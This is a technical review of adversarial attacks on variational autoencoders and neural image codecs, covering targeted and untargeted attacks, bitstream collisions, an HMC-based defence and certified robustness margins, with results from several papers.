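On images of street numbers, the latent attack succeeded far more often than the VAE-loss attack. With the same picture of a zero as the target, about 85 of 100 reconstructions from the latent attack were convincing zeros, against about 5 from the VAE-loss attack. The latent attack's perturbations were about a fifth larger on average, which hardly explains the gap. The VAE-loss attack probably failed because its search didn't find a suitable perturbation. Its objective was more direct, since it compared the pictures themselves, and the latent attack found perturbations of similar size that produced the zero.

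That advantage did not hold everywhere. On handwritten digits the two attacks did equally well, and on faces Kos and colleagues got better results from the VAE loss, with slightly smaller perturbations. They had found their VAE-loss attack very successful, and noted that it seemed similar to the attack that produced the blurring Tabacof and colleagues reported. So the early evidence doesn't support a general rule that attackers should compare codes instead of pictures.

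Kos and colleagues concentrated on targeted attacks but also tried two untargeted ones. The first, an untargeted version of the latent attack, failed because of the unbounded objective described for the two-pixel model, so its failure is no evidence of robustness. The second took a single gradient step on the VAE loss. Of 100 digits, none changed class when the plain VAE reconstructed them, and only two did with the VAE-GAN. This is little evidence of robustness, because one step is a weak search.

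### A single score for resistance

Tabacof and Valle, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, returned to the subject with Gondim-Ribeiro in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* (2018). Their example of the threat is a contract that turns into a different contract in transmission. The success rates of Kos and colleagues count any picture of the right class, so they would count any contract as a success, even one with the wrong sum in it. The rates also need labelled data. The 2016 plots avoid both problems, but a reader can only compare them by eye.

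For each pair of images, Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues ran the attack with 51 penalty weights (zero and 50 positive values), plotted distortion against distance to the target as in 2016, and joined the points. They called this the distortion–distortion curve and used the area under it as a score. An area near 1 means that the reconstruction stayed far from the target even under heavy distortion, while an area near 0 means that a small perturbation was enough to bring it close.

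If a curve falls in a straight line and reaches the target at a distortion of h, the area under it is h/2. A score of 0.25 would therefore correspond to a perturbation half as large as the difference between the two pictures.

They scored several models on the same 20 random pairs per dataset and averaged 128 runs for every point, because VAEs sample their codes at random. One model, DRAW, is a recurrent VAE that builds its image over several steps. Its optional attention mechanism restricts each step to a small window of the image. The table gives average areas multiplied by 100, with the latent-space attack before the slash and the output-space attack after it.

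| Model | Digits | Street numbers | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE with fully connected layers | 27 / 35 | 19 / 19 | 31 / 27 |
| VAE with convolutional layers | 35 / 56 | 18 / 19 | 28 / 24 |
| DRAW with attention, 1 step | 35 / 48 | 27 / 27 | 36 / 35 |
| DRAW without attention, 16 steps | 71 / 29 | 74 / 21 | 81 / 29 |
| DRAW with attention, 16 steps | 91 / 69 | 96 / 34 | 97 / 40 |

On street numbers, the 16-step DRAW with attention scored 96 against the latent-space attack but only 34 against the output-space attack, so testing only the latent-space attack would have made the model seem almost immune. One possible reason for the gap is that DRAW produces a new code at each step, so the latent-space attack has to match 16 codes, each of which depends on the earlier steps. The output-space attack only has to make the final image match the target.

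Since an attacker can use whichever attack works better, the lower of the two scores is the fairer measure of resistance. By that measure, the 16-step DRAW with attention was still the most resistant model on all three datasets, though its lead was much smaller than in the latent-space scores. Without attention, the 16-step DRAW scored only slightly higher than the plain VAE, with 29 against 27 on digits, 21 against 19 on street numbers, and 29 against 27 on faces. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues credited both recurrence and attention with making DRAW more resistant. The lower scores are strong evidence that attention helps, but the benefit from the 16 recurrent steps is smaller and less consistent.

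By 2018, researchers had shown that they could steer a reconstruction towards a chosen picture. On these models, however, none of the attacks produced a convincing target without visibly changing the input image, so a careful sender would have noticed the changes.

### The same threat on learned image codecs

The early experiments used small images and models that nobody used for compression. Chen and Ma (2021), in *Towards Robust Neural Image Compression*, attacked neural image codecs, and an appendix covers targeted attacks. An attacker rarely needs to replace a whole street scene, so Chen and Ma aimed only at a car's number plate and gave everything else a lower weight. The decoded plate moved closer to their chosen number. Allowing a little perturbation around the plate made the attack more efficient, because a codec's layers mix each pixel with its neighbours.

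Such codecs are now moving into practical use. Lu, Shi and Ma (2026), in *End-to-End Learned Image Coding*, note that most modern ones are a form of VAE and that industry standards such as JPEG AI already exist. Unlike the models of 2017, these codecs round the encoder's code to discrete values and pack them into a string of bits. Two codes that round to the same values give the same bits, so an attacker does not have to match the target's code exactly.

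Madden, Dorje and Li (2025), in *Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations*, used this to produce altered images that compress to exactly the same bits as a target image, so the receiver decodes the same output for both. Ordinary gradient descent on the distance between codes failed because either the codes never came close enough or the altered image turned into the target. Restricting the attack to every third row of pixels solved this.

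The attack succeeded every time on two simple codecs at their three lowest quality settings. At the fourth setting it succeeded in 32% to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset, and at the fifth and above it never succeeded. These codecs compress more than JPEG only below the fifth setting, so they were vulnerable at the settings where they are most useful. The attack succeeded at most 33% of the time on a codec with a more elaborate probability model, and never on JPEG.

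The attack had no perturbation budget and stopped once the bits matched. The altered images still looked like their reference images but had visible noise, with an average MS-SSIM of 0.71 to 0.75. MS-SSIM measures how similar two images look at several scales, and 1 means identical. Madden and colleagues also ran standard PGD with an L-infinity budget of 0.1 and got no matches.

As a defence, they ran parts of the codec at half the usual numerical precision, and the success rate fell to zero. This protects a system that relies on the exact bits, such as a digital signature computed from the compressed file. It may do less for the receiver in the kitten scenario, because in an earlier trial with reduced precision, the codes came as close to the target's as before and only the exact match failed. A code that close could still decode into an image very like the target.

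### What a target gives the evaluator, and what it costs

A target makes success easy to recognise. Anyone can see whether a 7 has come out as a 0, a classifier can count such cases, and two bit strings either match or don't. With an unsupervised attack, the evaluator has to decide how much damage is enough, and people may still accept a picture even when the pixel distance is large.

The drawback, as in the two-pixel model, is that the result depends on which images the evaluator happens to pick. Kos and colleagues ran the latent attack on digits once with a random image of each digit as the target and once with the average code of all training images of that digit. The table gives how often reconstructions reached the chosen class, as a range over the nine other digits the attack started from.

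| Chosen digit | One random image as target | Average code as target |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0–55% | 47–100% |
| 6 | 100% | 53–100% |
| 8 | 0% | 12–100% |

The model, attack and penalty weight were the same in both columns. Someone who saw only the random 8 would wrongly conclude that no attacker can make this model produce an 8.

By the other success rate, attacks with the random 8 as the target changed the class of reconstructions of the digits 1 to 9 (leaving out 8) every time, but never changed the class of reconstructions of 0. This would happen if the classifier labeled every attacked reconstruction a 0. The attack may well have matched its target closely, and the problem may have been the target image, whose own reconstruction the classifier perhaps also labeled a 0. An evaluator can test for this by reconstructing and classifying each target before the attack.

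Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues reduced the problem by using the same 20 pairs for every model, so that no model got easier targets than another. Other pairs could still reverse a close ranking. Chen and Ma point out a related difficulty in training a model to withstand supervised attacks, which is that there are far too many possible targets to include in training. They suggest defending one specific task at a time.

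An average over random pairs can make a model look safer than it is against the attacker in the kitten scenario. That attacker chooses both pictures, can try thousands of kittens for a single payment request, and needs only one that works. The attack's best result for each target, over many reference images, would estimate the risk more closely.

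## Both attacks tried on the same variational autoencoders

Kos and colleagues tried untargeted attacks in 2017, but these were too weak to compare with their targeted attacks. In 2021, Kuzina and colleagues ran both kinds on the same VAEs.

### The 2021 experiments on pictures of clothing

The models were VAEs with codes of 128 numbers, trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Kuzina and colleagues trained one model for each of five values of β, from 0.5 to 10. Their supervised attack solves

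minimise SKL[ q(z|xᵣ + e), q(z|xₜ) ] over all e with ‖e‖ ≤ 1,

where SKL is the symmetric KL divergence. Their unsupervised attack solves

maximise ‖Je‖² over all e with ‖e‖ ≤ 1,

where J is the Jacobian of the encoder's means at the reference image. If the norm is L2, as their 2022 table of attacks lists it, a perturbation spread evenly over the 784 pixels changes each one by less than 4% of the brightness range.

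Apart from the target, the two objectives differ in that the symmetric KL includes the standard deviations, while ‖Je‖² covers only the means. The supervised attack also evaluates the real encoder at every step, whereas the unsupervised attack relies on derivatives at the reference image and doesn't account for changes in the encoder's behavior farther away.

For the supervised attack, Kuzina and colleagues paired each of 50 reference images with 10 targets, producing 500 adversarial images. The unsupervised attack has no targets, so they ran it from six random starting points for each of 50 reference images, producing 300 adversarial images. They picked the images at random from the test set, with equal numbers from each class.

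### Four measures, one of which needs a target

They scored the attacks with four measures:

- The latent distance, which is the symmetric KL divergence between the encoder's distributions for the altered image and for the reference.
- The MS-SSIM between the reference and the altered image, which should stay near 1 if the change is hard to see.
- The MS-SSIM between the reconstructions of the reference and of the altered image, which should be low if the attack did damage.
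- The MS-SSIM between the reconstructions of the target and of the altered image, which should be high if a supervised attack worked.

Of the four measures, only similarity to the target's reconstruction requires a target. The other three apply to both kinds of attack, so in principle one can use them to compare supervised and unsupervised results. A supervised attack needs the fourth measure because an attack can ruin a picture without turning it into the target, which is also why Kos and colleagues needed a second success rate.

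The paper's formula for latent distance sums over all adversarial images, though the text describes every measure as an average. With a sum, the total for 500 supervised attacks would exceed the total for 300 unsupervised ones even if each attack moved the latent code equally far.

### Larger β shrinks the latent distance but doesn't stop the attack

Earlier work had suggested that VAEs become harder to attack as β grows. Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019), in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, found that training methods meant to give each code entry a separate meaning, such as using a large β, also made VAEs more resistant to attacks with a target image but worsened their reconstructions.

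When they measured latent distance, Kuzina and colleagues also found that the supervised attack moved the code less as β increased. However, the reconstructions of the altered images were still closer to the target's reconstruction than to the reference's, and the attacker had not needed a more visible perturbation. Unsupervised attacks gave a similar result and still succeeded at large β.

The likely explanation is that a larger β brings all codes closer together by giving more weight to the penalty in VAE training. The average divergence from the standard Gaussian fell from 22.5 at β = 0.5 to 3.9 at β = 10. This divergence is an upper limit on how much information the code carries about the image. At 22.5, the code can carry at most enough information to pick out one of about six billion equally likely options, compared with one of about 50 at 3.9. If the codes of a boot and a shirt are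 already close, an attacker can get from one to the other with a small change to the code.

Suppose a code has a single entry. In one model, the means for the reference and target are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.2, so the symmetric KL between them is 50. In another model, the means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, so the symmetric KL is 2. An attack that reaches the target exactly scores 50 on the first model and 2 on the second. The second model therefore looks 25 times more robust, even though the attack fully succeeded on both.

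Dividing each latent distance by the distance between the reference's and the target's codes would remove this effect. An unsupervised attack has no target, so the divisor could instead be the average distance between the codes of random pairs of test images. The same caution applies to Khan and Storkey's finding that the largest eigenvalue falls as β rises, since that eigenvalue also measures how far a perturbation moves the code.

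Similarity to the target can increase at large β regardless of the attack, because reconstructions get blurrier and two blurry garments resemble each other more than two sharp ones do. Blur should also increase similarity to the reference, so it is more informative that the attacked reconstructions were closer to the target than to the reference.

### Attacking a model with many levels of codes

A hierarchical VAE divides its code into several groups of entries, called levels. The encoder first produces a distribution for the top level, then one for each lower level based on the image and the codes drawn at the levels above. Vahdat and Kautz (2020) built NVAE, a hierarchical VAE with around 30 levels that could generate realistic faces. When they held the top levels fixed and redrew the rest, the overall structure of the face mostly stayed the same. The lowest levels mainly affected fine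 detail.

Willetts and colleagues had proposed combining a hierarchy with their other training methods. A hierarchy alone doesn't seem to improve robustness, since Kuzina and colleagues mention that Willetts and colleagues saw no gain from hierarchical VAEs with up to five levels. NVAE was a harder test because it was much deeper.

For NVAE, Kuzina and colleagues restricted the supervised objective to the top levels, assuming that the lower ones hold details of little use to the attacker. They attacked a model trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, using 15 references with 3 targets each, for 45 adversarial images. The successful ones took on the target's head position, hairstyle and smile.

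The table gives their results. The column for code entries comes from the level sizes that Vahdat and Kautz list for their 64 × 64 CelebA model, which has five levels of 1,280 numbers at the top, then ten of 5,120 and twenty of 20,480.

| Top levels attacked | Code entries in those levels | Similarity of altered image to reference | Similarity of reconstruction to reference's | Similarity of reconstruction to target's | Latent distance |
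|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,280 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 270 |
| 2 | 2,560 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 281 |
| 4 | 5,120 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 328 |
| 8 | 21,760 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 803 |

Judged by its reconstructions, the attack on eight levels mostly failed as a supervised attack, although its latent distance of 803 was by far the largest and would rank it as the strongest. Its reconstructions were the least like the target and the most like the reference of any attack, and they were slightly closer to the reference (0.46) than to the target (0.42). The attack on two levels produced the reconstructions most like the target, although its latent distance was only 281.

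The latent distances in different rows are probably not comparable. The KL divergence between two hierarchical codes is the sum of one nonnegative term per level. If the latent distance covers only the attacked levels, as the paper's notation suggests, adding levels can raise it but not lower it for the same altered image. The distance per code entry falls from 0.21 for one level to 0.04 for eight, but it isn't a good measure of damage either, because changing one top-level entry can affect the whole face, while changing a low-level entry may affect only a few strands of hair.

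Attacking more levels worked less well, plausibly because the attacker has one budget for all of them, and the part used to match the target's fine details is unavailable for changing the face. The search may also have been harder, since each level depends on the codes drawn at the levels above it.

The table does not include how similar the reconstructions of the reference and target were before the attack. Two portraits with the face in the same place have a lot in common, so some of the 0.42 similarity may predate the attack.

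*Discouraging posterior collapse in hierarchical Variational Autoencoders using context* (2023) avoids the problem with latent distances by scoring its attacks on images alone. It compares two deep hierarchical VAEs, attacking 50 test images from five starting points each and plotting the MS-SSIM of the reconstructions against the number of attacked levels. The VAE that also receives a summary of the image, computed with a discrete cosine transform, was more robust than the one without it, and much more so on digits and small colour photographs when the attack covered two levels.

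In 2021, Kuzina and colleagues also used NVAE to compute an anomaly score for the altered faces, based on the VAE's training objective. The altered faces always scored as more anomalous than the real photographs. A defender might be able to detect such attacks this way, though the researchers did not try to keep the score low.

All of the 2021 attacks on NVAE had a target.

### A defence tested without targets

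A year later the same researchers concentrated on unsupervised attacks instead. *Defending Variational Autoencoders from Adversarial Attacks with MCMC* (Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak, 2022), the first version of their *Alleviating* paper, proposed a defence that corrects the latent code before decoding it, without changing the trained VAE. They assumed an attacker who has the encoder but not the decoder.

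The defence works because the attacker fooled the encoder but barely changed the picture. If the encoder gives a slightly noisy 4 the code of a 0, the decoder will output a 0, which doesn't look like the input. The defender can therefore search for a code that decodes into something closer to the input. To do this, the defender draws codes from the true posterior p(z|x), which is proportional to p(x|z)p(z). The factor p(x|z) is large if z decodes into something like the input image x, and p(z) is large if z is a typical code.

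To draw these codes, Kuzina and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which treats the code as a ball on a hilly surface. The height of the surface at z is

U(z) = −log p(x|z) − log p(z),

so good codes lie in the valleys. HMC starts at the code the encoder gave. At each step it gives the ball a random push, follows its path for a short time using the gradient of U, and then accepts or rejects the new position by a rule that makes the accepted codes follow the posterior in the long run. After several hundred steps, the decoder reconstructs the image from the last code.

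In a one-pixel example, the decoder turns a code z into a pixel of brightness z, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The attacker leaves the pixel at 0.1 but gets the encoder to output the code 3. U is about 425 higher at 3 than at 0.1, and the posterior is a narrow Gaussian around 0.1 with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The chain therefore moves from 3 to around 0.1 and stays there, as it would from any other starting code the attacker chose.

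They also proved a bound on how far the corrected code can be from normal. Write q⁽ᵗ⁾ for the distribution of the code after t steps of the chain, and TV for total variation distance. Then

TV[q⁽ᵗ⁾(z|xᵣ + e), q(z|xᵣ)] ≤ TV[q⁽ᵗ⁾(z|xᵣ + e), p(z|xᵣ + e)] + √(½ KL[q(z|xᵣ)‖p(z|xᵣ)]) + o(√‖e‖).

The first term on the right shrinks as the chain runs longer. The KL term measures how well the encoder approximates the posterior on the unaltered image, so the attacker can't affect it. The remainder becomes negligible for small enough perturbations, but the bound doesn't quantify it for an L-infinity budget as large as 0.2.

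The paper doesn't explicitly justify testing with unsupervised attacks, but they suit the defence. The defender wants the altered image's code to return to the reference's normal code, and any other result is a failure, whatever picture it produces. An unsupervised attack directly opposes that goal, and the evaluator doesn't have to choose targets. The bound doesn't involve a target either, and Kuzina and colleagues describe the defence as agnostic to how the attack was built. That is a reasonable inference, but they didn't test the defence against supervised attacks.

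### How much the defence restored

For each of 50 reference images, the unsupervised attack ran 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts to maximise the symmetric KL divergence, producing 500 adversarial images per dataset. The models were a plain VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE, which penalises statistical dependence between code entries. For the last two, Kuzina and colleagues trained versions with β at 2, 5 and 10 and kept the most robust. The table gives the MS-SSIM between the reconstructions of the reference and the adversarial image at an L-infinity budget of 0.2, first without and then with the defence.

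| Model | Digits | Clothing | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.36 → 0.76 | 0.47 → 0.54 | 0.19 → 0.90 |
| β-VAE | 0.50 → 0.69 | 0.41 → 0.50 | 0.38 → 0.87 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.45 → 0.65 | 0.42 → 0.52 | 0.20 → 0.87 |

The defence helped in every case, but by very different amounts. On clothing, the plain VAE gained only 0.07. The scores with and without the defence each have a standard error of 0.03, so if we treat them as independent, the gain is less than twice the standard error of the difference. The gains on both kinds of digits are far too large to be noise.

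The scores without the defence are also relevant to the 2021 result about β. Raising β helped on digits, but on clothing both modified models scored slightly worse than the plain VAE, even though Kuzina and colleagues had picked the best of three β values.

The defence was much less effective for a classifier that takes the latent codes as input. Under a label-based attack with the same budget, it raised the share of predictions that survived from 5% to 19% on digits and from 1% to 13% on clothing. With no attack, the defended classifier scored 90% on digits and 78% on clothing. On coloured digits, the defence raised the share of colour predictions that survived from 6% to 62%, but the share of digit predictions only from 2% to 11%. A high MS-SSIM under the encoder attack therefore does not guarantee that the codes are safe to use for other tasks.

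Kuzina and colleagues also tested directly whether HMC moves the codes to more probable places. For 500 attacks on digits, they compared the posterior probability of the reference's code with that of the attacked code, before and after the correction. The ratio shifted in the expected direction (p = 0.029). This is fairly weak support, because the p-value came from hundreds of attacks, many of which probably shared a reference image.

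They then attacked NVAE without a target, on digits and faces, again through its top levels. The defence improved the similarity of the reconstructions at every budget they tried, but with 1,000 steps of HMC, it raised the time to reconstruct a face from 0.43 seconds to 63 seconds. On smaller models, most of the benefit came within the first 100 steps, which would take about 6.5 seconds on NVAE.

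### An attacker who knows about the defence

The attacker in these tests did not know about the correction. Kuzina and colleagues also tried an attacker who runs HMC while building the perturbation and maximises the squared distance between the corrected codes of the altered image and the reference. This attack is still unsupervised, but f is now the encoder followed by the HMC chain.

The attack with HMC in its objective failed at ordinary budgets, leaving the two reconstructions about as similar to each other as the two input images were. The same objective without HMC did much more damage, but the defence then repaired that damage.

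At very large budgets, the uninformed attacker kept adding noise until the picture was meaningless, while the informed attacker redrew the digit, turning one 4 into a 0 and another into a 9. The redrawn digits aren't really a failure of the defence, because the altered inputs do show a 0 and a 9, and a good autoencoder should reconstruct them that way.

The failure at ordinary budgets is weaker evidence than it seems, because the attacker ran a new random chain after each update. This made the gradient noisy, so its direction could change every time. Averaging the gradient over many chains before each step would reduce the noise but require more computation. A later test suggests that a more persistent attacker could do better.

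*Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* applied the HMC defence to several autoencoders and optimised unsupervised attacks against the defended models. Each attack looked for a single perturbation that would spoil the reconstructions of many images. Compared with the strongest ordinary attack, a new attack that also rewards changes in the network's intermediate layers caused up to 102% more distortion for NVAE, 78% more for a β-VAE, 35% more for a VAE with a total correlation penalty, and 15% more for an autoencoder with a diffusion-based decoder.

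So the apparent strength of the defence depended a good deal on the attack, though the defence still reduced overall distortion. The figure for NVAE may also overstate the new attack's advantage. The ordinary attack on NVAE covered all levels jointly, and in the 2021 table the attack on eight levels did worse than those on fewer. Those attacks had a target, so the result may not carry over here, but an attack on the top levels alone would have been a useful baseline.

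Other researchers have adopted the 2022 attack as a standard test. *A Note on Generalization in Variational Autoencoders* (2023) uses it to measure robustness on Fashion-MNIST with the same 50 references, ten starts and 50 steps, at a budget of 0.1. It also runs the attack on small colour photographs, with 20 references, 100 steps and a budget of 0.05. The test is easy to copy exactly because there are no targets to select.

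### Neither paper settles which attack is stronger

If "stronger" means moving the response farther from normal, then by definition the supervised attack can at best match the unsupervised one when both are solved exactly with the same f, D and budget. We can't tell from the 2021 experiments which search gets farther in practice, because the supervised attack optimised the same symmetric KL that Kuzina and colleagues then used as the latent distance, while the unsupervised attack optimised a linear approximation based only on the means. A larger latent distance for the supervised attack might only reflect this advantage.

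Averages can hide cases where the unsupervised attack fails to find the largest possible shift. For one reference, the ten supervised attacks might move the code by 4 to 20, with an average of 10, while all six unsupervised runs move it by 15. The averages would favour the unsupervised attack, even though it missed the shift of 20 that the supervised attack found with one of its targets. Neither paper reports the largest shift for each reference, which would reveal such cases.

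For NVAE, the supervised results are from 2021 and the unsupervised ones are from 2022, and their perturbation budgets differ. A perturbation of L2 size 1, spread evenly over a 64 × 64 colour image, changes each value by 0.009, whereas the smaller of the two 2022 budgets for faces allowed changes of 0.05.

The 2022 test of four choices of D, each with and without a target, comes closest to a direct comparison. Kuzina and colleagues drew no conclusion from it about the two kinds of attack. Its two scores would also have favoured the unsupervised attack, since both count any departure from the reference's normal result as success. A supervised attack that turned one sneaker into another exactly as intended would score badly on both.

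## Finding and bounding the worst reconstruction without a target

The unsupervised attacks that Kuzina and colleagues ran mainly compared codes. But in the two-pixel model, the perturbation that moved the code farthest hardly changed the picture. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020) attacked the picture directly with a maximum damage attack, which searches for the worst reconstruction within the budget. They also worked out how large a perturbation a VAE should be able to withstand.

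### The maximum damage attack

Write μ(x) and σ(x) for the encoder's means and standard deviations and g for the decoder. The attack solves

maximise ‖ g( μ(xᵣ + e) + σ(xᵣ + e) · noise ) − g( μ(xᵣ) ) ‖₂ over all e with ‖e‖₂ ≤ δ.

With PGD, each step of the search goes like this:

1. Encode the altered image and draw a code from the resulting Gaussian.
2. Decode that code into a picture.
3. Measure the L2 distance from this picture to the reference's normal reconstruction, g(μ(xᵣ)).
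4. Update the perturbation with the gradient of this distance, computed through both networks.

Camuto and colleagues describe the distance in their text as measured from the original image, but their formula uses the original's reconstruction instead. This choice can change which perturbation counts as the worst. Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.6, the model normally reconstructs it as 0.4, and the attacker can push the reconstruction to either 0.15 or 0.7. The worse result is 0.15 if distance is measured from the original image, but 0.7 if it is measured from the normal reconstruction, even though 0.7 is closer to the true brightness than 0.4 is.

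By the triangle inequality, the two distances differ by at most the model's ordinary reconstruction error, so the choice matters most for models that produce blurry reconstructions. Measuring from the original image's reconstruction isolates the attack's effect, while measuring from the original image also counts errors the model would have made anyway.

### A margin for a model with random output

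For a classifier, one can define a margin as the largest perturbation size at which the label never changes. A VAE's reconstruction has no such threshold, and it varies between runs on the same image. Camuto and colleagues therefore call a VAE r-robust to a perturbation if, with probability above one half, the reconstruction of the perturbed image is within distance r of the reconstruction of the original. The margin R of an image is the size below which the VAE is r-robust to every perturbation.

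If r is too small, the sampling noise alone breaks the condition. Camuto and colleagues state that r must exceed √(2T), where T is the total variance that the noise causes in the reconstructed pixels. Their proof uses Markov's inequality and shows only that such an r is large enough, so a smaller one may also work. For a single pixel with Gaussian noise of standard deviation s, the formula gives 1.41s, but 0.68s is enough.

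Their main result is a lower bound on the margin:

R ≥ σ_min · Φ⁻¹(P) / ‖J‖_F, plus terms that become negligible for small perturbations.

Here σ_min is the encoder's smallest standard deviation for this image, and P is the probability that the reconstruction is within r without an attack. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. ‖J‖_F is the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the encoder's means, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

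To see where this comes from, suppose that 90% of the codes drawn for the reference decode acceptably. The attack shifts the whole distribution of codes, and r-robustness fails once half of the codes are bad. This takes the smallest shift when a flat boundary separates good codes from bad ones and the distribution is narrowest in the direction of the boundary. The boundary is then Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 standard deviations away, so a shift of that length puts half of the codes on the wrong side. Dividing this shift by the norm of the Jacobian gives the size of the perturbation.

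For the two-pixel encoder diag(3, 1), the Frobenius norm is √10, or 3.16. With standard deviations of 0.5 and P = 0.9, the margin is at least 0.20. Using the top singular value, 3, in the denominator is also valid and gives 0.21. The difference can be much larger in a real network. With a code of 20 entries, the size Camuto and colleagues used for digits and clothing, the Frobenius norm can be up to 4.5 times the top singular value.

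The bound is not a strict guarantee for most networks, because it assumes that the encoder's means are linear near the reference and that the perturbation leaves the standard deviations unchanged. For ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear, the linear approximation of the means is exact as long as the perturbation stays within one piece.

It also suits noisy encoders better than nearly deterministic ones, because one has to estimate P by sampling. If 1,000 sampled reconstructions all land within r, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that P is at least 0.997, which allows a shift of 2.7 standard deviations. That shift is tiny in the VAEs behind latent diffusion models, where the standard deviations are almost zero.

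### Predicted margins compared with attacks

Camuto and colleagues checked the bound on five trained networks and 25 images. To estimate the actual margin, they ran the maximum damage attack with a large budget and several restarts, drew many reconstructions of the attacked image, and lowered the budget until most of the reconstructions stayed within r. The estimated margins rose almost linearly with the predicted margins and were fairly close to them.

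Close agreement between the estimated and predicted margins is good evidence for both the attack and the bound, because they err in opposite directions. An attack can miss the worst perturbation, which makes the estimated margin too large, while the bound assumes the worst possible decoder, which makes the predicted margin too small. If the two nearly agree, both must be close to the true margin, provided the neglected terms are small.

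The maximum damage attack also did less damage to images with larger estimated margins, with damage measured by how well the attacked code still explained the original image. This result is less informative because the same attack produced both the margins and the damage.

According to the formula, noisier encoders should have larger margins. Adding a constant of up to 1 to the standard deviations increased the estimated margin at r = 4, and so did raising β. With too much noise, the reconstructions become so poor that r-robustness fails even without an attack.

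The result for β is compatible with the 2021 finding that supervised attacks still succeed at large β. Blurrier reconstructions are more alike, so more of them, possibly including the target's, lie within a fixed distance r of each other.

### Fixing the margin before training

Camuto and colleagues could compute a margin only after training the model. In *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2022) chose the margin in advance by limiting the networks' Lipschitz constants. A network's Lipschitz constant is the smallest number K such that two outputs are never more than K times as far apart as their inputs. For a linear encoder, K is the top singular value. For a neural network, the limit has to hold everywhere, not only near one reference image.

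Let the decoder have Lipschitz constant at most a and the encoder's means at most b, and let the standard deviations σ be the same for every image. Barrett and colleagues also replace the probability of one half by a level α that the user picks. Then, for every image and every perturbation smaller than

R = √( (1 − α)(r/a)² − 4‖σ‖² ) / b,

the reconstructions of the altered and unaltered images differ by at most r with probability above α. If the expression under the root is negative, the formula gives no guarantee.

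The proof starts from the fact that two codes less than r/a apart must decode into pictures less than r apart. The average squared distance between a code drawn for the altered image and one drawn for the original is at most b²‖e‖² + 4‖σ‖². By Markov's inequality, the probability that this squared distance exceeds (r/a)² is therefore at most that bound divided by (r/a)². Requiring this ratio to stay below 1 − α and solving for ‖e‖ gives the formula.

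Markov's inequality is crude when α is close to 1, so Barrett and colleagues derive a second margin from a sharper estimate for Gaussian noise and use the larger of the two. The table gives the resulting guarantees for r = 8, ‖σ‖ = 0.1 and a code of 10 entries, the settings they used with α = 0.5.

| Lipschitz limit on each network | Guaranteed margin, α = 0.5 | Guaranteed margin, α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
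| 5 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.05 | None |

These perturbations are small. A perturbation with an L2 size of 0.22, spread evenly over a 784-pixel digit, changes each pixel by about two of 255 brightness levels.

If the standard deviations vary with the image, the margin does too, and it also depends on how fast they can change. The printed formula for this case has 4‖σ‖ where the derivation gives 4‖σ‖². When ‖σ‖ is below 1, the misprint only makes the margin smaller than necessary, but for larger values it would overstate the guarantee.

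To enforce the limits, Barrett and colleagues adjust every layer's weight matrix during training until all its singular values are 1. They use an activation function that sorts small groups of numbers, so it never stretches distances. They then multiply each layer's output by a constant. In a three-layer network with a limit of 5, that constant is the cube root of 5, or about 1.71.

### What the limits bought and what they cost

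Barrett and colleagues used the maximum damage attack to estimate margins on digits and clothing. These estimates were always larger than the guaranteed margins, as they should be, and often much larger. Part of the gap comes from multiplying the two networks' limits together, which overstated the true maximum threefold in the two-pixel autoencoder. The search may also have missed some damaging perturbations, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how loose the guarantee is.

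The limits also improved measured robustness. On randomly selected digits, the limited VAEs had larger estimated margins on average than a standard VAE at every limit tested, and tighter limits gave larger margins.

Reconstruction quality fell as robustness rose. Barrett and colleagues found that limits between about 5 and 10 were useful. Below that range the reconstructions were too poor, and above it the models were about as easy to attack as standard ones. The limited encoders also spread their codes far beyond the standard Gaussian, probably because a network that can't stretch distances much needs more room to keep different images apart. A code drawn from the standard Gaussian may therefore lie in a region the decoder never learned. Weighting the penalty in VAE training more heavily reduced this problem.

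Barrett and colleagues also tried a supervised latent-space attack. The example they show starts from a handwritten 7 and targets a 2. As the budget grew, the reconstruction looked more like a 2 on both a standard VAE and one with limits of 5, but at any given budget the attack worked less well on the limited VAE. A maximum damage attack with a budget of 3 corrupted the standard VAE's reconstructions but left the limited VAE's intact.

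The limits helped against both kinds of attack, but the evidence is stronger for maximum damage attacks, where the results include margins for many images. The supervised results are pictures of one kind of substitution, with no success rate.

### Certificates since 2025

Xu, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training*, obtain guarantees without limiting Lipschitz constants or fixing the standard deviations. Their method, CIVET, first computes a range for every mean and standard deviation the encoder can output within the budget. It then finds a box in latent space that contains a randomly drawn code with a chosen probability, whichever permitted perturbation the attacker picks. The decoder's worst error over that box is an upper limit on the damage, and training lowers this limit.

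Suppose a code entry's mean can lie anywhere from 1.0 to 1.4 and its standard deviation is at most 0.1. To contain 95% of draws, the box must run from about 0.84 to 1.56. If the code has 64 such entries and the box must contain all of them at once in 95% of draws, each entry's range widens to about 0.68 to 1.72.

The table gives their mean squared errors on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The certified errors hold with 95% probability. Xu and colleagues credit their latent-space attack to Kos and colleagues, but describe it as maximising the KL divergence, so it has no target.

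| Training | No attack | Latent-space attack | Maximum damage | Certified upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0041 | 0.0562 | 0.0801 | 0.2098 |
| On attacked images | 0.0043 | 0.0173 | 0.0093 | 0.0760 |
| Lipschitz limits | 0.0112 | 0.0178 | 0.0252 | 0.0267 |
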